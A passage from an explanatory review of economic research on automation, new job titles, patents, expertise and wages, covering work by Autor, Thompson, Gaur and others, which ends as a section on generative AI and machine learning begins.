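In the model, automating a junior occupation can lead firms to automate more of the jobs above it. If fewer people start as analysts, fewer acquire the skills to become managers, and the shortage of managers gives firms a reason to automate management too. An occupation that seems safe on its own may therefore be exposed through the jobs that lead to it. Young people can respond by starting in other occupations, and in Gaur's simulations this reduces the effect on relative wages and spreads the gains more evenly among workers with different skills.

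*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the same economy can settle into either a high or a low rate of learning on the job. Cheaper automation raises welfare in the high-learning case, but in the low-learning case it can push the economy into a trap where people acquire too few skills.

Interest in these models has grown with concern about young workers and generative AI. But Gaur observes only how people moved between jobs, and simulates the effects of automation. The data come from profiles on a networking site, which probably describe the careers of office workers better than those of cleaners or assemblers. The people in the data chose their first jobs when experienced workers' career paths were a reasonable guide to their own. Someone choosing today has to guess which jobs will still lead to better ones in ten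 years, and wrong guesses would make the adjustment slower and more costly than in the simulations.

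## Evidence from job titles and patents: automation and augmentation

The studies described so far score jobs on a fixed list of tasks, so they can show people leaving routine work but cannot record tasks that did not exist when the government compiled the list. The 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for example, has no entry for servicing wind turbines. Yet as jobs disappeared from farms, textile mills and mines, they multiplied in medicine, software and entertainment. Acemoglu and Restrepo had inferred the reinstatement effect of new tasks only from industry totals.

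In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new tasks directly, using job titles and patents from 1940 to 2018. They call an invention automation if it replaces the labor going into an occupation, and augmentation if it improves or extends what the occupation produces. A mail-sorting machine automates the work of mail handlers, while solar panels augment the work of electricians by giving them a new service to sell.

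### Finding new job titles

The Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Its coders then look up each answer in an index that sorts about 35,000 occupational titles into a few hundred broader occupations. When coders repeatedly find a title that fits no entry, they refer it to managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The economist Jeffrey Lin pioneered using these additions to track new work in 2011.

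Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index, using software and extensive checking by hand to discard titles that were only reworded. They did not count "software applications developer" as new, for instance, because the index already listed "software developer." The titles they counted as new include "airplane designer" (added by 1950), "mental-health counselor" (1970), "artificial intelligence specialist" (2000) and "sommelier" (2010). Many of the new titles reflect changes in taste or income rather than inventions.

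Restaurants employed sommeliers long before 2010, so the date of a title shows when a specialty became common, not when someone first practiced it. The index also keeps old titles in case they recur, so economists can't use it to track when work dies out, only when new work appears.

### How much work is new, and who does it

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles the census had added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs. Public census data do not show how many people hold each title, so the economists assumed an occupation's workers are spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5 percent of its workers as doing new work.

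The same four economists later counted people instead. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used confidential records of how about 18 million workers described their jobs on the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, in 2011 and from 2014 to 2023. Software matched each description to the most similar title within the person's occupation. By this count, 18.3 percent of workers held jobs introduced since 1970. The older method gives 32.8 percent for the same period.

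| Occupation group | New since 1970, older method | New since 1970, direct count |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Production | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| All workers | 32.8% | 18.3% |

The older method overestimates new work because a title can enter the index while few people use it. The 60 percent figure depends on the same method, so it is probably too high as well. Reducing it in the same proportion would give about a third. The true figure may be higher, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to attract workers. The direct count is probably too low, because Autor and colleagues treated doubtful matches as old work.

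The two methods agree much better on where new work appears. Between 1940 and 1980, new work was distributed roughly like existing work, and much of it was in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Occupations such as secretaries, bookkeepers and mechanics gained titles and workers. After 1980, new work shifted to professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. In the direct count, production and clerical jobs made up 42 percent of employment in new work in 1950, while professional and managerial jobs made up 41 percent in 2011–2023.

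Two changes in routine occupations after 1980 therefore help explain job polarization. Machines took over tasks in these occupations, and the occupations largely stopped being a major source of new specialties. Among college graduates, new professional work fully offset the decline in new middle-paid work. Among people with a high school education or less, most of the new work that replaced it was in personal and health services, which pay less.

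Education also affects who gets new work within an occupation. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a new title than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. People under 30 were slightly more likely to hold one than older workers in otherwise similar jobs, perhaps because they had more reason to learn something new. City dwellers and women were also more likely to hold new titles than comparable workers, and the self-employed were less likely.

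### Sorting patents by what they resemble

Autor and colleagues studied where new work comes from by comparing the text of every US utility patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. The first, from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, describes what workers do and represents the occupation's inputs. The second is the occupation's list of titles in the census index, which represents its outputs, since a title such as "solar photovoltaic electrician" names the product or service the worker provides.

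The procedure can be followed for one occupation, computer systems analysts and computer scientists:

1. The 2000 edition of the index lists "artificial intelligence specialist" under this occupation and the previous edition does not, so the occupation gains a new title for that decade.
2. All the index titles under the occupation form one text, which stands for its output. The task descriptions in the 1977 *Dictionary*, with any job titles deleted, form another, which stands for its input.
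3. A language-processing model converts every word into a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar numbers. Averaging these lists, with more weight on distinctive words, gives a single list for each text and each patent.
4. The economists calculate how similar each patent is to each text and keep the closest 15 percent of matches in each decade. One patent from the 2010s, "Methods and apparatus for storing confidential information," is close to the titles of computer scientists, so it counts as augmentation for them.
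5. They add up the matched patents for each decade, giving more weight to those that later patents cite often. The logarithm of the total is the occupation's exposure to augmentation. Matches with the task descriptions give its exposure to automation in the same way.

The patent for storing confidential information also resembles the task descriptions of billing clerks, so it counts as automation for them. Each label applies to a specific pairing of a patent with an occupation.

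Occupations with many augmentation patents tend to have many automation patents too. The correlation was 0.63 from 1940 to 1980 and 0.74 from 1980 to 2018. One reason is that a growing market rewards inventors both for improving a product and for finding ways to make it with less labor. Another may be that the method does not fully separate the two kinds of patent.

The exceptions make a comparison possible. Elevator operators, telegraph operators and typesetters were more exposed to automation than to augmentation before 1980. After 1980, the same was true of machinists and cabinetmakers, while industrial engineers were more exposed to augmentation. Bookkeepers were somewhat more exposed to augmentation than to automation between 1940 and 1980, when clerical work was still growing.

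### What followed each kind of innovation

A simple comparison of occupations could mislead if demand drives both patenting and the creation of new kinds of work. When Americans want more medical care, inventors patent more medical devices and hospitals create more specialties, even if the devices have no effect on the specialties. Autor and colleagues therefore looked for changes in patenting that did not come from current demand.

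They used breakthrough patents, which Bryan Kelly and co-authors had identified by comparing patent texts over time. A breakthrough's text has little in common with patents from the previous five years and much in common with those from the next ten. Chemistry supplied a growing share of breakthroughs between 1920 and 1960, and electronics and information technology came to dominate after that. A burst of breakthroughs in a field led to more patents in the same field about two decades later. Patenting in the field had not been unusually high in the decade before the burst, which makes it less likely that breakthroughs just occur in fields that are already busy.

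The economists then used whether an occupation had above-median exposure to breakthroughs two decades earlier as an instrument for its current exposure, controlling for its exposure to patents of all kinds at that earlier time. The table shows the percentage difference over a decade associated with 10 percent more patents of each kind. Asterisks mark estimates statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

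| Outcome | Augmentation: simple comparison | Augmentation: breakthroughs | Automation: simple comparison | Automation: breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job titles | +2.1* | +2.0* | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Employment | +0.14* | +0.36* | −0.10* | −0.42* |
| Total pay, adjusted for who works there | +0.15* | +0.44* | −0.10* | −0.39* |

Occupations with more augmentation patents gain more new job titles and more jobs, while those with more automation patents have weaker employment growth and no detectable difference in new titles. The employment effects look small because they are estimated for a 10 percent difference in exposure. The breakthrough estimates imply that employment in an occupation with twice as many augmentation patents as another would grow about 2.5 percent more over a decade, and employment in one with twice as many automation patents would grow about 3 percent less.

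Autor and colleagues got similar results for the first row when they removed each decade's new job titles before matching the patents. They checked this because they had measured augmentation by comparing patents with job titles and then used it to predict new titles, which might make the result true by construction. A new title such as "wind turbine technician" would match patents about wind turbines as soon as it entered the index. The employment figures do not have this problem, because they come from separate census data.

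The employment results also indicate that the automation measure is more than a noisy version of the augmentation measure. A noisy version would show a weaker effect in the same direction as augmentation, but automation patents are associated with falling employment.

The evidence on pay is less clear. For augmentation, total pay rises by more than employment, so pay per worker rises by about 0.08 percent. For automation, total pay falls by no more than employment, which implies that pay per worker does not fall. Cortes found that pay for routine work fell when he followed the same people, so the likely reason is again that the better-paid workers stay in shrinking occupations. The table adjusts for schooling, age, sex and race, but not for differences in ability among people alike in these respects.

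The breakthrough method assumes that an old breakthrough affects an occupation only through the patents that followed it, which may not always be true. For example, advances in computing in the 1970s could also have changed what universities taught or what consumers bought, and either change could have affected jobs twenty years later. The estimates for 1940 to 1980 are also less reliable, because breakthroughs predict later patents less well in that period.

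Autor and colleagues suggest that the balance has shifted from augmentation toward automation. In the simple comparison, the employment gain from 10 percent more augmentation patents fell from 0.21 percent per decade before 1980 to 0.08 percent afterwards, while the loss from 10 percent more automation patents grew from 0.03 to 0.20 percent. In the breakthrough estimates, the gain fell from 0.52 to 0.28 percent and the loss grew from 0.28 to 0.51 percent, but these changes are well within their margins of error. They say that their measures are too new to settle whether automation has sped up. A patent from 1950 also may not represent the same amount of innovation as one from 2010.

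All of these estimates compare occupations within the same industry, so they cannot show whether augmentation created as many jobs nationally as automation destroyed. Workers who leave an automated occupation may find jobs in another. Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann compared commuting zones instead and found that service employment grew faster in places more exposed to automation patents. Both findings can be true if automation shrinks particular occupations while local services hire the workers who leave, as in Autor and Dorn's goods-and-services model.

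### New work without new inventions

Few patents resemble the work of waiters or practical nurses, yet these occupations kept gaining new job titles. Autor and colleagues attribute this to changes in what people buy. Spending patterns vary with age, so the researchers used the population's changing age structure to predict which industries would grow and which occupations those industries would need. After 1980, occupations with a 10 percent larger predicted rise in demand had about 1.5 percent more new titles than others with the same exposure to augmentation. Demand mattered most for new work in personal services and care, while augmentation mattered most for occupations such as electrical engineers and systems analysts.

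Falling demand had the opposite effect. Occupations in industries that faced growing Chinese competition added fewer job titles between 1990 and 2018. The same occupations had shown no clear shortfall between 1970 and 1990, before the imports surged. Import competition therefore seems to have prevented some specialties from developing in manufacturing areas, in addition to eliminating existing jobs.

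The Second World War provides a test of whether government spending can have a similar effect. The United States financed large factories for war production, and Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum had found that counties with these factories saw lasting growth in employment and higher earnings for local men. Autor and colleagues compared counties that received a new plant worth at least \$10 million with similar counties that did not, excluding the major manufacturing centers and the neighbors of counties with plants.

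In 1940 the share of workers in new work was almost the same in both groups. By 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and 0.61 points higher within manufacturing. Nearly all of the difference was in jobs linked to technology. Much of the new work seems to have gone to people who already lived there. Workers who had been in these counties in 1940 were 0.4 points (about 7 percent) more likely to be in new work ten years later than comparable workers elsewhere.

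The equal shares in 1940 are reassuring, but they cover only one year, at the end of the Depression, and planners did not choose the sites at random. The effect is also too small to explain most of the rise in local men's earnings. The evidence still shows that demand for a product can create new specialties in places where no local invention came first. It therefore supports the results from imports and population change, using a different kind of shock.

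### What new work pays

New work may pay more because few people yet have the skills for it. In the surveys from 2011 to 2023, people in jobs introduced since 1970 earned 15.6 log points more than people in older jobs, mostly because new titles tend to appear in higher-paying occupations. Among workers with similar personal characteristics in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium was 1.8 log points. In 1950, the corresponding premium for jobs introduced since 1930 was 1.4 log points.

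Autor and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify which new titles arose from technology. It put "wind turbine erector" in this group but not "drama therapist." Its labels matched human judgment for 95 of the 100 titles checked. The table gives the premium in log points over similar workers in jobs that existed by 1970, grouped by the period in which the title first appeared.

| Title first appeared | All new work | Linked to technology | Other new work |
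|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.7 | +9.1 | +3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −1.3 |

The pattern would arise if a specialty paid well until enough people learned it. But all the earnings come from the same years, so the table compares newer jobs with older ones and does not follow any job as it ages. The titles of the 1970s may never have paid a premium. Autor and colleagues think this less likely because the premium is smaller for older titles in both technology-linked and other new work, and it is hard to see why recent jobs of both kinds would happen to be better paid.

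The paper's conclusion and a summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describe the premium as more durable for work linked to technology. The table only partly supports this. The premium for such work is larger at every age, but it also falls further, from 9.1 points to almost nothing.

New work is not necessarily well paid, even if it pays more than other work in the same occupation. Before any adjustment, people in the newest jobs without a link to technology earned about 10 log points less than people in old jobs, because many of these new jobs are in low-paid occupations. They earned more only when compared with others in the same occupation. The earnings figures are annual and not adjusted for hours, so part of any premium may come from working longer.

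New work might also attract people who would have earned more anyway. To examine this, Autor and colleagues linked the records of 1.8 million workers across the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Of those in new work in 1940, 19 percent were in new work again in 1950, compared with 7 percent of other workers, and some had moved to an even newer title. Those in new work in 1940 earned 1.0 log point more in 1950 than similar workers, whether or not they were still in new work.

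When the economists also allowed for earnings in 1940, the lasting gain shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The premium for being in new work in 1950 stayed at 3.4 points. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that new work pays more at the time, but much weaker that it gives people skills that raise their later earnings. The linked sample also consists mostly of men, since many women changed their names when they married.

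### Where automation ends and augmentation begins

Some new titles may be new names for existing jobs. An employer can rename a "personnel clerk" a "human resources associate" without changing the work. The Census Bureau and the economists each screen out the obvious cases, but they cannot observe the work itself. A wage premium does not rule out relabeling, because employers may give fashionable titles to the staff they already pay best. Relabeling is a less convincing explanation for the results on imports and wartime plants, because there is no obvious reason a new factory would lead to new names for old work. It is most plausible where the premium is small, as it is for most new work not linked to technology.

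The patent measures have a different weakness, because similar text does not show that anyone used the invention. Many patents never become products, and companies keep some important inventions secret instead of patenting them. Similar text can also be misleading about what an invention does. One patent counted as automation for laundry workers is a 1979 design for a wash-and-wear coat. The coat does not do a laundry worker's job, though it may mean fewer customers need one. A patent for an X-ray machine could resemble the duties of a radiologic technologist whether the machine replaces the technologist or needs one to run it.

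Such errors matter less when an occupation has hundreds of matches, and the opposite effects on employment suggest that the two measures capture different things on average. The measures are much less reliable for any single invention.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) question the distinction itself in *The Turing Transformation*, arguing that automating one person's task often augments someone else. Suppose accounting software takes over a bookkeeper's calculations. The bookkeeper loses work, but a baker who never learned accounting can now run a shop without hiring a bookkeeper. Whether the software automates or augments depends on whose job one looks at. Automating one task in a job can also augment the worker who holds it, as when a lawyer gains from faster legal research.

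Erik Brynjolfsson and John Markoff had argued that research on artificial intelligence should take a more human-centered path. Agrawal and colleagues replied that researchers who set out to automate a human task may end up helping more people than they replace. In their view, the effect on inequality depends on which workers had been doing the task. Less skilled workers may gain if software takes over something that only well-paid specialists could do, but the gains may go to managers if it takes over the work of their clerks.

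The patent evidence is compatible with much of this. Autor and colleagues found that patents from the 2010s that augment computer scientists most often automate the work of technicians and clerical staff. But some inventions improve one occupation's output without an obvious loss to another, so the choice between automation and augmentation is not always just about who gains and who loses. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers, and it is hard to name a job it replaced.

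The objection does reveal a gap in the measurement, because the method detects augmentation only where a patent resembles an occupation's titles. Accounting software would probably count as automation for bookkeepers, whose work it resembles, and as augmentation for programmers, whose titles it resembles. The baker's gain would not appear at all, because accounting software does not resemble the title "baker."

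## Evidence on expertise: which tasks automation removes

Employment in routine occupations fell, but pay did not fall consistently, and clerical pay even rose in routine-heavy commuting zones. Falling demand for routine work should have reduced both employment and pay.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) illustrates the puzzle with two clerical occupations. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, kept inventories and computed prices. Both did a lot of routine work, and computers took over much of it.

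| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: real hourly pay | \$13.07 | \$18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: real hourly pay | \$14.30 | \$12.43 | −13% |

Some of the accounting clerks' raise reflected general wage growth. Average real pay rose by about 6 log points a decade, so over the 38 years accounting clerks gained only about 10 log points relative to the average worker, while inventory clerks lost about 37.

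Autor and Thompson's explanation is that computers left the two occupations with different work. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with the harder reconciliations and problem-solving. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and inventory clerks kept the counting and stocking.

### How losing tasks can raise or lower pay

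Expertise here means the ability to do a task that most people need training to do. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) compares crossing guards, who earn a median of \$36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn a median of \$137,380. Both prevent collisions, but almost any adult could quickly learn to be a crossing guard, while very few could guide aircraft.

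In their model, workers can do any task up to their level of expertise. Each occupation combines expert tasks with simple ones, and each worker in it must do all the tasks that machines don't. Professionals file their own travel claims, for instance, because only the traveler knows what each expense was for. In Acemoglu and Autor's assignment model, by contrast, each task goes to a single group of workers, so a professional would never do work that a clerk could do more cheaply.

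Suppose a translated letter takes an hour of formatting, which anyone could do, and an hour of translation, which only 20 people in a city can do. A translator finishes four letters a day and sells them for \$50 each, earning \$200. Other jobs in the city pay \$100 a day. Demand for letters has an elasticity of 2, so halving the price quadruples sales. Free software then takes over one of the two tasks:

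| | Before | Software formats | Software translates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters per worker per day | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| People able to do the job | 20 | 20 | Everyone |
| Price of a letter | \$50 | \$35 | \$12.50 |
| Daily pay | \$200 | \$283 | \$100 |
| Employment | 20 | 20 | 160 |

Productivity doubles in both cases. If software does the formatting, the 20 translators produce twice as many letters and the price per letter falls by less than half, so their pay rises. If software does the translating, anyone can format the results, so people enter the occupation until it pays no more than other jobs.

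The outcome in the middle column depends on the model's assumption that demand is elastic. If the elasticity were 0.5, the price would have to fall to \$12.50 for customers to buy twice as many letters, and the translators would earn \$100 a day even though they had kept the expert task.

The full model applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. It ranks expert tasks from 0 to 1 by difficulty and identifies each occupation by its hardest task. Every occupation also includes generic tasks, which anyone can do and machines cannot. Machines do all expert tasks up to a level *I*, which rises over time. A worker with expertise *e* can enter any occupation whose hardest task is no higher than

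$$E = \max(e, I)$$

With the values that Autor and Thompson use in their illustrations, half the tasks are generic in an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6. When *I* is 0.3, machines do a quarter of its tasks, but workers still need expertise of 0.6. Their pay rises as *I* approaches 0.6, because machines make them more productive. Once *I* reaches 0.6, only generic tasks remain, so pay drops to the level of jobs that anyone can do, and employment jumps. As *I* rises further, employment in the occupation gradually declines, because occupations that opened up more recently are more productive. In the model, every advance in automation increases total output and makes some workers worse off.

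Autor and Thompson also argue that removing simple tasks reduces the number of people who qualify for a job, but their formal model does not produce this result. All 20 translators could already translate, so none loses the job when software takes over the formatting. Employment falls only relative to occupations that have become open to everyone, so the model cannot explain why half a million accounting clerk jobs disappeared. Perhaps the tasks were not fully bundled, and some junior clerks who mostly filed and added could not take on the harder work. Or perhaps, as Autor and Thompson acknowledge, fewer clerks could meet the demand for bookkeeping because each was more productive. That would explain the lost jobs more easily than it would explain the higher pay.

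### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

To test these ideas, Autor and Thompson used the words in job descriptions to infer how much expertise each task requires. Their method draws on an idea from neuroscience called the efficient coding hypothesis. Speakers want to be brief but also to be understood, so an economist will say "elasticity" to another economist but use a longer phrase made of common words with a stranger. A specialized word is therefore a sign of knowledge that outsiders lack.

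Their score depends on how rare a word is and how predictable its subject is. "Elasticity" is rare and usually appears in writing about economics. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but writers on law, medicine and literature all use it, so it counts as less expert. The data come from a 1995 guide for educators that covers 140,000 words in 60,000 samples of text. The guide rates each word by

$$\text{SFI} = 10 \times (\log_{10} U + 4)$$

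where *U* is the word's frequency per million words, adjusted downward if it appears in only a few subjects. A difference of 10 points means a tenfold difference in frequency. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer.

The economists subtracted each rating from 100, so that higher scores mean more expertise, and averaged these scores over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. They then rescaled the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across occupations in 1980. Some rare words, such as "mop," do not indicate expertise, so the economists limited the scores of words that fourth-graders know.

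If the score measures expertise, occupations with higher scores should pay more. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 more in 2018. These gaps shrink to 14 and 17 log points after adjustment for workers' education, and to 7 and 12 within the same broad group of occupations. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on the future of work, Autor and Thompson give the unadjusted figures as if they were already adjusted for education and occupation group. The adjusted figures still show that the score predicts differences in pay that schooling does not.

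The economists next identified which tasks each occupation had lost and gained between the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 edition of O\*NET. The two sources rarely describe the same task in the same words, so the economists compared the descriptions by meaning, using the same kind of language-processing model as the patent study. They treated two tasks as the same if their descriptions were similar enough, and set the cutoff after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

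File clerks put material into cabinets in both years, but the software found no 2018 counterpart for operating a keypunch. The removed tasks made up 13.2 percent of the 1977 list and had an average score of −1.55, compared with 0.22 for the whole occupation. Removing them raised the occupation's score by 0.132 × (0.22 + 1.55), or 0.23. The added tasks, such as entering data into computer systems, made up 5.3 percent of the 2018 list and scored −4.79, compared with an average of 0.51. Adding them lowered the score by 0.053 × (0.51 + 4.79), or 0.28. Overall, file clerks' work became slightly less expert.

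Losing tasks can raise or lower an occupation's expertise score. Proofreaders lost mostly simple tasks, so their work became more expert. One of the simplest tasks in their 1977 description was placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board. Dispatchers' score fell because they lost comparatively expert tasks, such as rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits.

### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

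Autor and Thompson applied these measures to 303 occupations that cover nearly all US employment and estimated how changes in tasks were related to changes in pay between 1980 and 2018:

$$\Delta \ln w_j = α + β_1\,\Delta \text{XPT}_j + β_2\,\Delta \text{TASK}_j + γ_{J(j)} + ε_j$$

The left side is the growth of average pay in occupation *j* per decade. ΔXPT is the change in its expertise score, and ΔTASK is the percentage change in its number of tasks. The *γ* term allows for differences among 12 broad groups of occupations, and *ε* is everything else. A second regression has employment on the left side. The table shows the estimated differences in growth, in log points per decade, all statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

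| Change in the occupation, per decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8 | −5.1 |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 percent | +3.3 | +14.3 |

Each row shows the effect of one change with the other held constant. The regression can separate their effects because the two changes are almost unrelated across occupations. For example, an occupation may lose many tasks of average difficulty, which leaves its expertise score unchanged, or lose only a few very simple ones, which raises it.

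Changes in the number of tasks move pay and employment in the same direction, as a shift in labor demand would, while changes in expertise move them in opposite directions, as a shift in labor supply would. The second pattern is more important evidence for the theory, because a model in which automation only reduces demand for workers would not produce it.

When the economists separate removed tasks from added ones, pay rises with expertise in both cases. The effect on employment is clear only for removed tasks, because the estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to be useful.

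The effects are also modest. Changes in expertise account for about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth that remains after the other controls. Clerical occupations gained more expertise than any other broad group, at about 0.03 standard deviations per decade. By the regression estimate, that would have raised clerical pay by only about 2 log points between 1980 and 2018. The score helps predict which occupations had faster pay growth, but explains little of the overall growth in clerical pay.

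### Routine tasks that were expert and routine tasks that were not

These estimates cover tasks that disappeared for any reason. The last test in Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* focuses on routine tasks. GPT-4.1, a language model, classified every task as abstract, routine or manual, and the economists agreed with 89 of the 100 classifications they checked.

| Tasks | Routine share, simple count | Routine share, weighted by employment |
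|---|---|---|
| In use in 1977 | 50% | 42% |
| Removed by 2018 | 66% | 46% |
| Added by 2018 | 17% | 21% |
| In use in 2018 | 32% | 36% |

By simple count, routine tasks were much more likely than others to disappear, as the 2003 theory predicts. When occupations are weighted by employment, however, routine tasks make up only a slightly larger share of removed tasks than of all tasks in 1977. Abstract tasks were also somewhat overrepresented among removed tasks. Most of the weighted decline in routine work comes from the kinds of tasks that occupations added.

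Autor and Thompson then calculated how each occupation's expertise score would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The score would have risen in about half of occupations and fallen in the other half. Routine tasks such as data entry and filing were among the simpler duties in professional and technical jobs, but in repetitive assembly and basic record-keeping, routine tasks were often the most expert part of the job.

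Relative pay rose in occupations where losing routine tasks would have raised the expertise score, and fell in those where it would have lowered the score. This could explain why researchers had found no consistent fall in pay in routine occupations, since gains in some offset losses in others. In the 2003 model, whether a task is routine determines both whether computers take it over and what happens to the pay of the people who did it. In the expertise account, the effect on pay depends on whether the routine tasks were harder or easier than the rest of the job.

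The predictions use only the 1977 descriptions, so later changes in an occupation cannot have influenced them. For each standard deviation of predicted gain in expertise, expertise rose by about 0.04 standard deviations and pay by about 5 log points. If the predictions were related to pay only through expertise, these figures would imply that a full standard deviation of expertise raises pay by about 136 log points, nearly eight times the direct estimate. Errors in measuring actual changes in expertise could account for part of this gap. But occupations in which routine tasks were the simple part may also have done well for other reasons, such as growing demand for professional work.

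The employment result is more fragile. Across the full sample, predicted gains in expertise have no detectable relationship with employment. A clear negative relationship appears only when the economists drop four occupations that shrank sharply: lathe operators, textile machine operators, office machine operators and telephone operators. The test also excludes typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because GPT-4.1 classified all of their tasks as routine, leaving no remaining work to score.

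These exclusions limit what the theory can explain. It assumes that every occupation keeps some work that machines cannot do, but automation sometimes takes nearly the whole job, as it did for telephone operators. The older theory, which focuses on how many tasks people lose, explains such cases better.

### Rare words, licenses and departing workers

Rare words are an imperfect sign of scarce ability. Dental assistants score 2.11 and computer scientists 1.33, yet computer scientists earn more than twice as much. Dental work doesn't necessarily take longer to learn than programming just because its terms may be unfamiliar to most readers. Managers have the opposite problem, because their job descriptions consist of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency." They are the only one of the 12 broad groups in which higher scores go with lower pay.

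The word guide dates from 1995, when few people still wrote about telegraph circuits, so the dispatchers' telegraph work may score highly partly because it was obsolete. If this is common, the method will overstate how much expertise occupations lost when old tasks disappeared.

Pay depends on more than expertise. Miners score almost 1 standard deviation below average on expertise and electricians about 0.9 above, but they earn nearly the same. Autor and Thompson cite Adam Smith's observation that coal miners earned more than blacksmiths because mining was dirtier and more dangerous. Unions can also raise pay in a job that many people could do, and licensing rules can keep out people who are able to do the work.

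Taxi driving shows how hard it is to separate these influences. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson uses it as an example of lost expertise, since drivers once needed to know a city's streets. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, makes the same point about London's taxi drivers and the navigation app Waze. According to MIT lecture slides (2026), the number of taxi drivers in the United States rose by 209 percent between 2000 and 2018. The model predicts such an increase when software takes over the expert task and leaves people the driving. But ride-hailing companies also bypassed the licenses that had limited the number of taxis in many cities. Either change would let more people become drivers and hold down pay, so the increase does not show how much navigation software mattered.

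Accounting clerks' average pay may have risen partly because lower-paid clerks left, which would be consistent with Cortes's finding that pay for routine work itself fell. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in pay for comparable workers from changes in who held the job. Their results suggest that both played a part, but are too imprecise to show how much each contributed. Their evidence on the occupation's pay therefore does not establish that the clerks who kept their jobs became better off.

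### Expertise and artificial intelligence

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson apply the framework to AI. They write that AI has arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox and so can take over expert tasks that older software could not. They recommend asking whether AI takes over the expert or the simple tasks in each job, because the same task can be expert in one job and simple in another. Proofreading, for instance, is a minor chore for a professor but a central skill for an editorial assistant.

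Writing standard code and looking up syntax are simple tasks for a senior software engineer. If AI does them, the engineer can spend more time on design, and the essay predicts higher pay. For a junior engineer, writing working code is the expert task. If AI does that, the essay predicts lower starting pay and possibly more jobs, because people who know what they want to build can enter the field without deep technical skills.

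Fewer traditional junior jobs could also leave future senior engineers with nowhere to learn. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, or something like medical residencies, to provide that training if experienced workers are valuable enough. This is more optimistic than Gaur's model of careers, in which automating junior jobs can lead firms to automate senior ones too.

In medicine, AI that diagnoses illness could lower doctors' pay and let nurse practitioners take on work that only doctors do now. Patients in rural areas, where specialists are scarce, might benefit most. But the law often prevents nurse practitioners from doing this work, and Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist any change. Expertise could then become less scarce without doctors' pay falling.

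The effect of automation on jobs also depends on the order in which machines take over tasks, so a forecast based on one stage can be wrong about another. Amazon's inventory systems first removed much of the thinking from warehouse work, and the company hired huge numbers of people to do the rest. It now plans to use robots for much of the physical work, which could leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

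These are all predictions from the framework, and the essay does not test them with data on AI. It also considers two longer-term scenarios. In one, AI creates work that nobody can yet imagine, much as earlier technologies created jobs for aircraft crews and geneticists. As Autor and colleagues argue, new work pays a premium while few people have the expertise for it. But the people who gain are usually not those whose expertise lost its value.

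In the other scenario, machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, and human labor is no longer scarce. This goes beyond the formal model, which assumes that some generic tasks always need people. Workers now receive about 60 percent of the value that industrial economies produce. Autor and Thompson argue that without that income, societies would need another way to distribute wealth, people would need other sources of purpose, and democracy might be at risk. They propose giving everyone a share of productive capital from birth, which would also be useful if the change were less extreme. They are confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

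## Generative AI: evidence from exposure measures and employment records

Generative AI produces text, images and computer code on request. It can draft a contract or diagnose a problem even though no programmer has written out the rules for either task. Both tasks are nonroutine by the 2003 definition, and the theory predicted that people who did such work would gain from computers. It is much less clear whether they will also gain from AI.

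### Machines that learn the rules

A conventional program follows steps that a person worked out in advance. In machine learning, people supply examples, and the computer repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers to reduce its errors on them. To learn to read messy handwriting on checks, for example, a system needs only many pictures of checks, each labeled with the correct amount. Language models learn in the same way to predict the next word in huge collections of writing, and in the process they pick up much that the writers knew but could not have explained.

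In 2003, Autor and colleagues did not cover neural networks, which are now used for most machine learning. In 2014, Autor described machine learning as an attempt to overcome Polanyi's paradox, but wrote that the obstacles to automating flexibility, judgment and common sense "remain immense." Computers were often less sophisticated than preschool children at tasks that needed these abilities.

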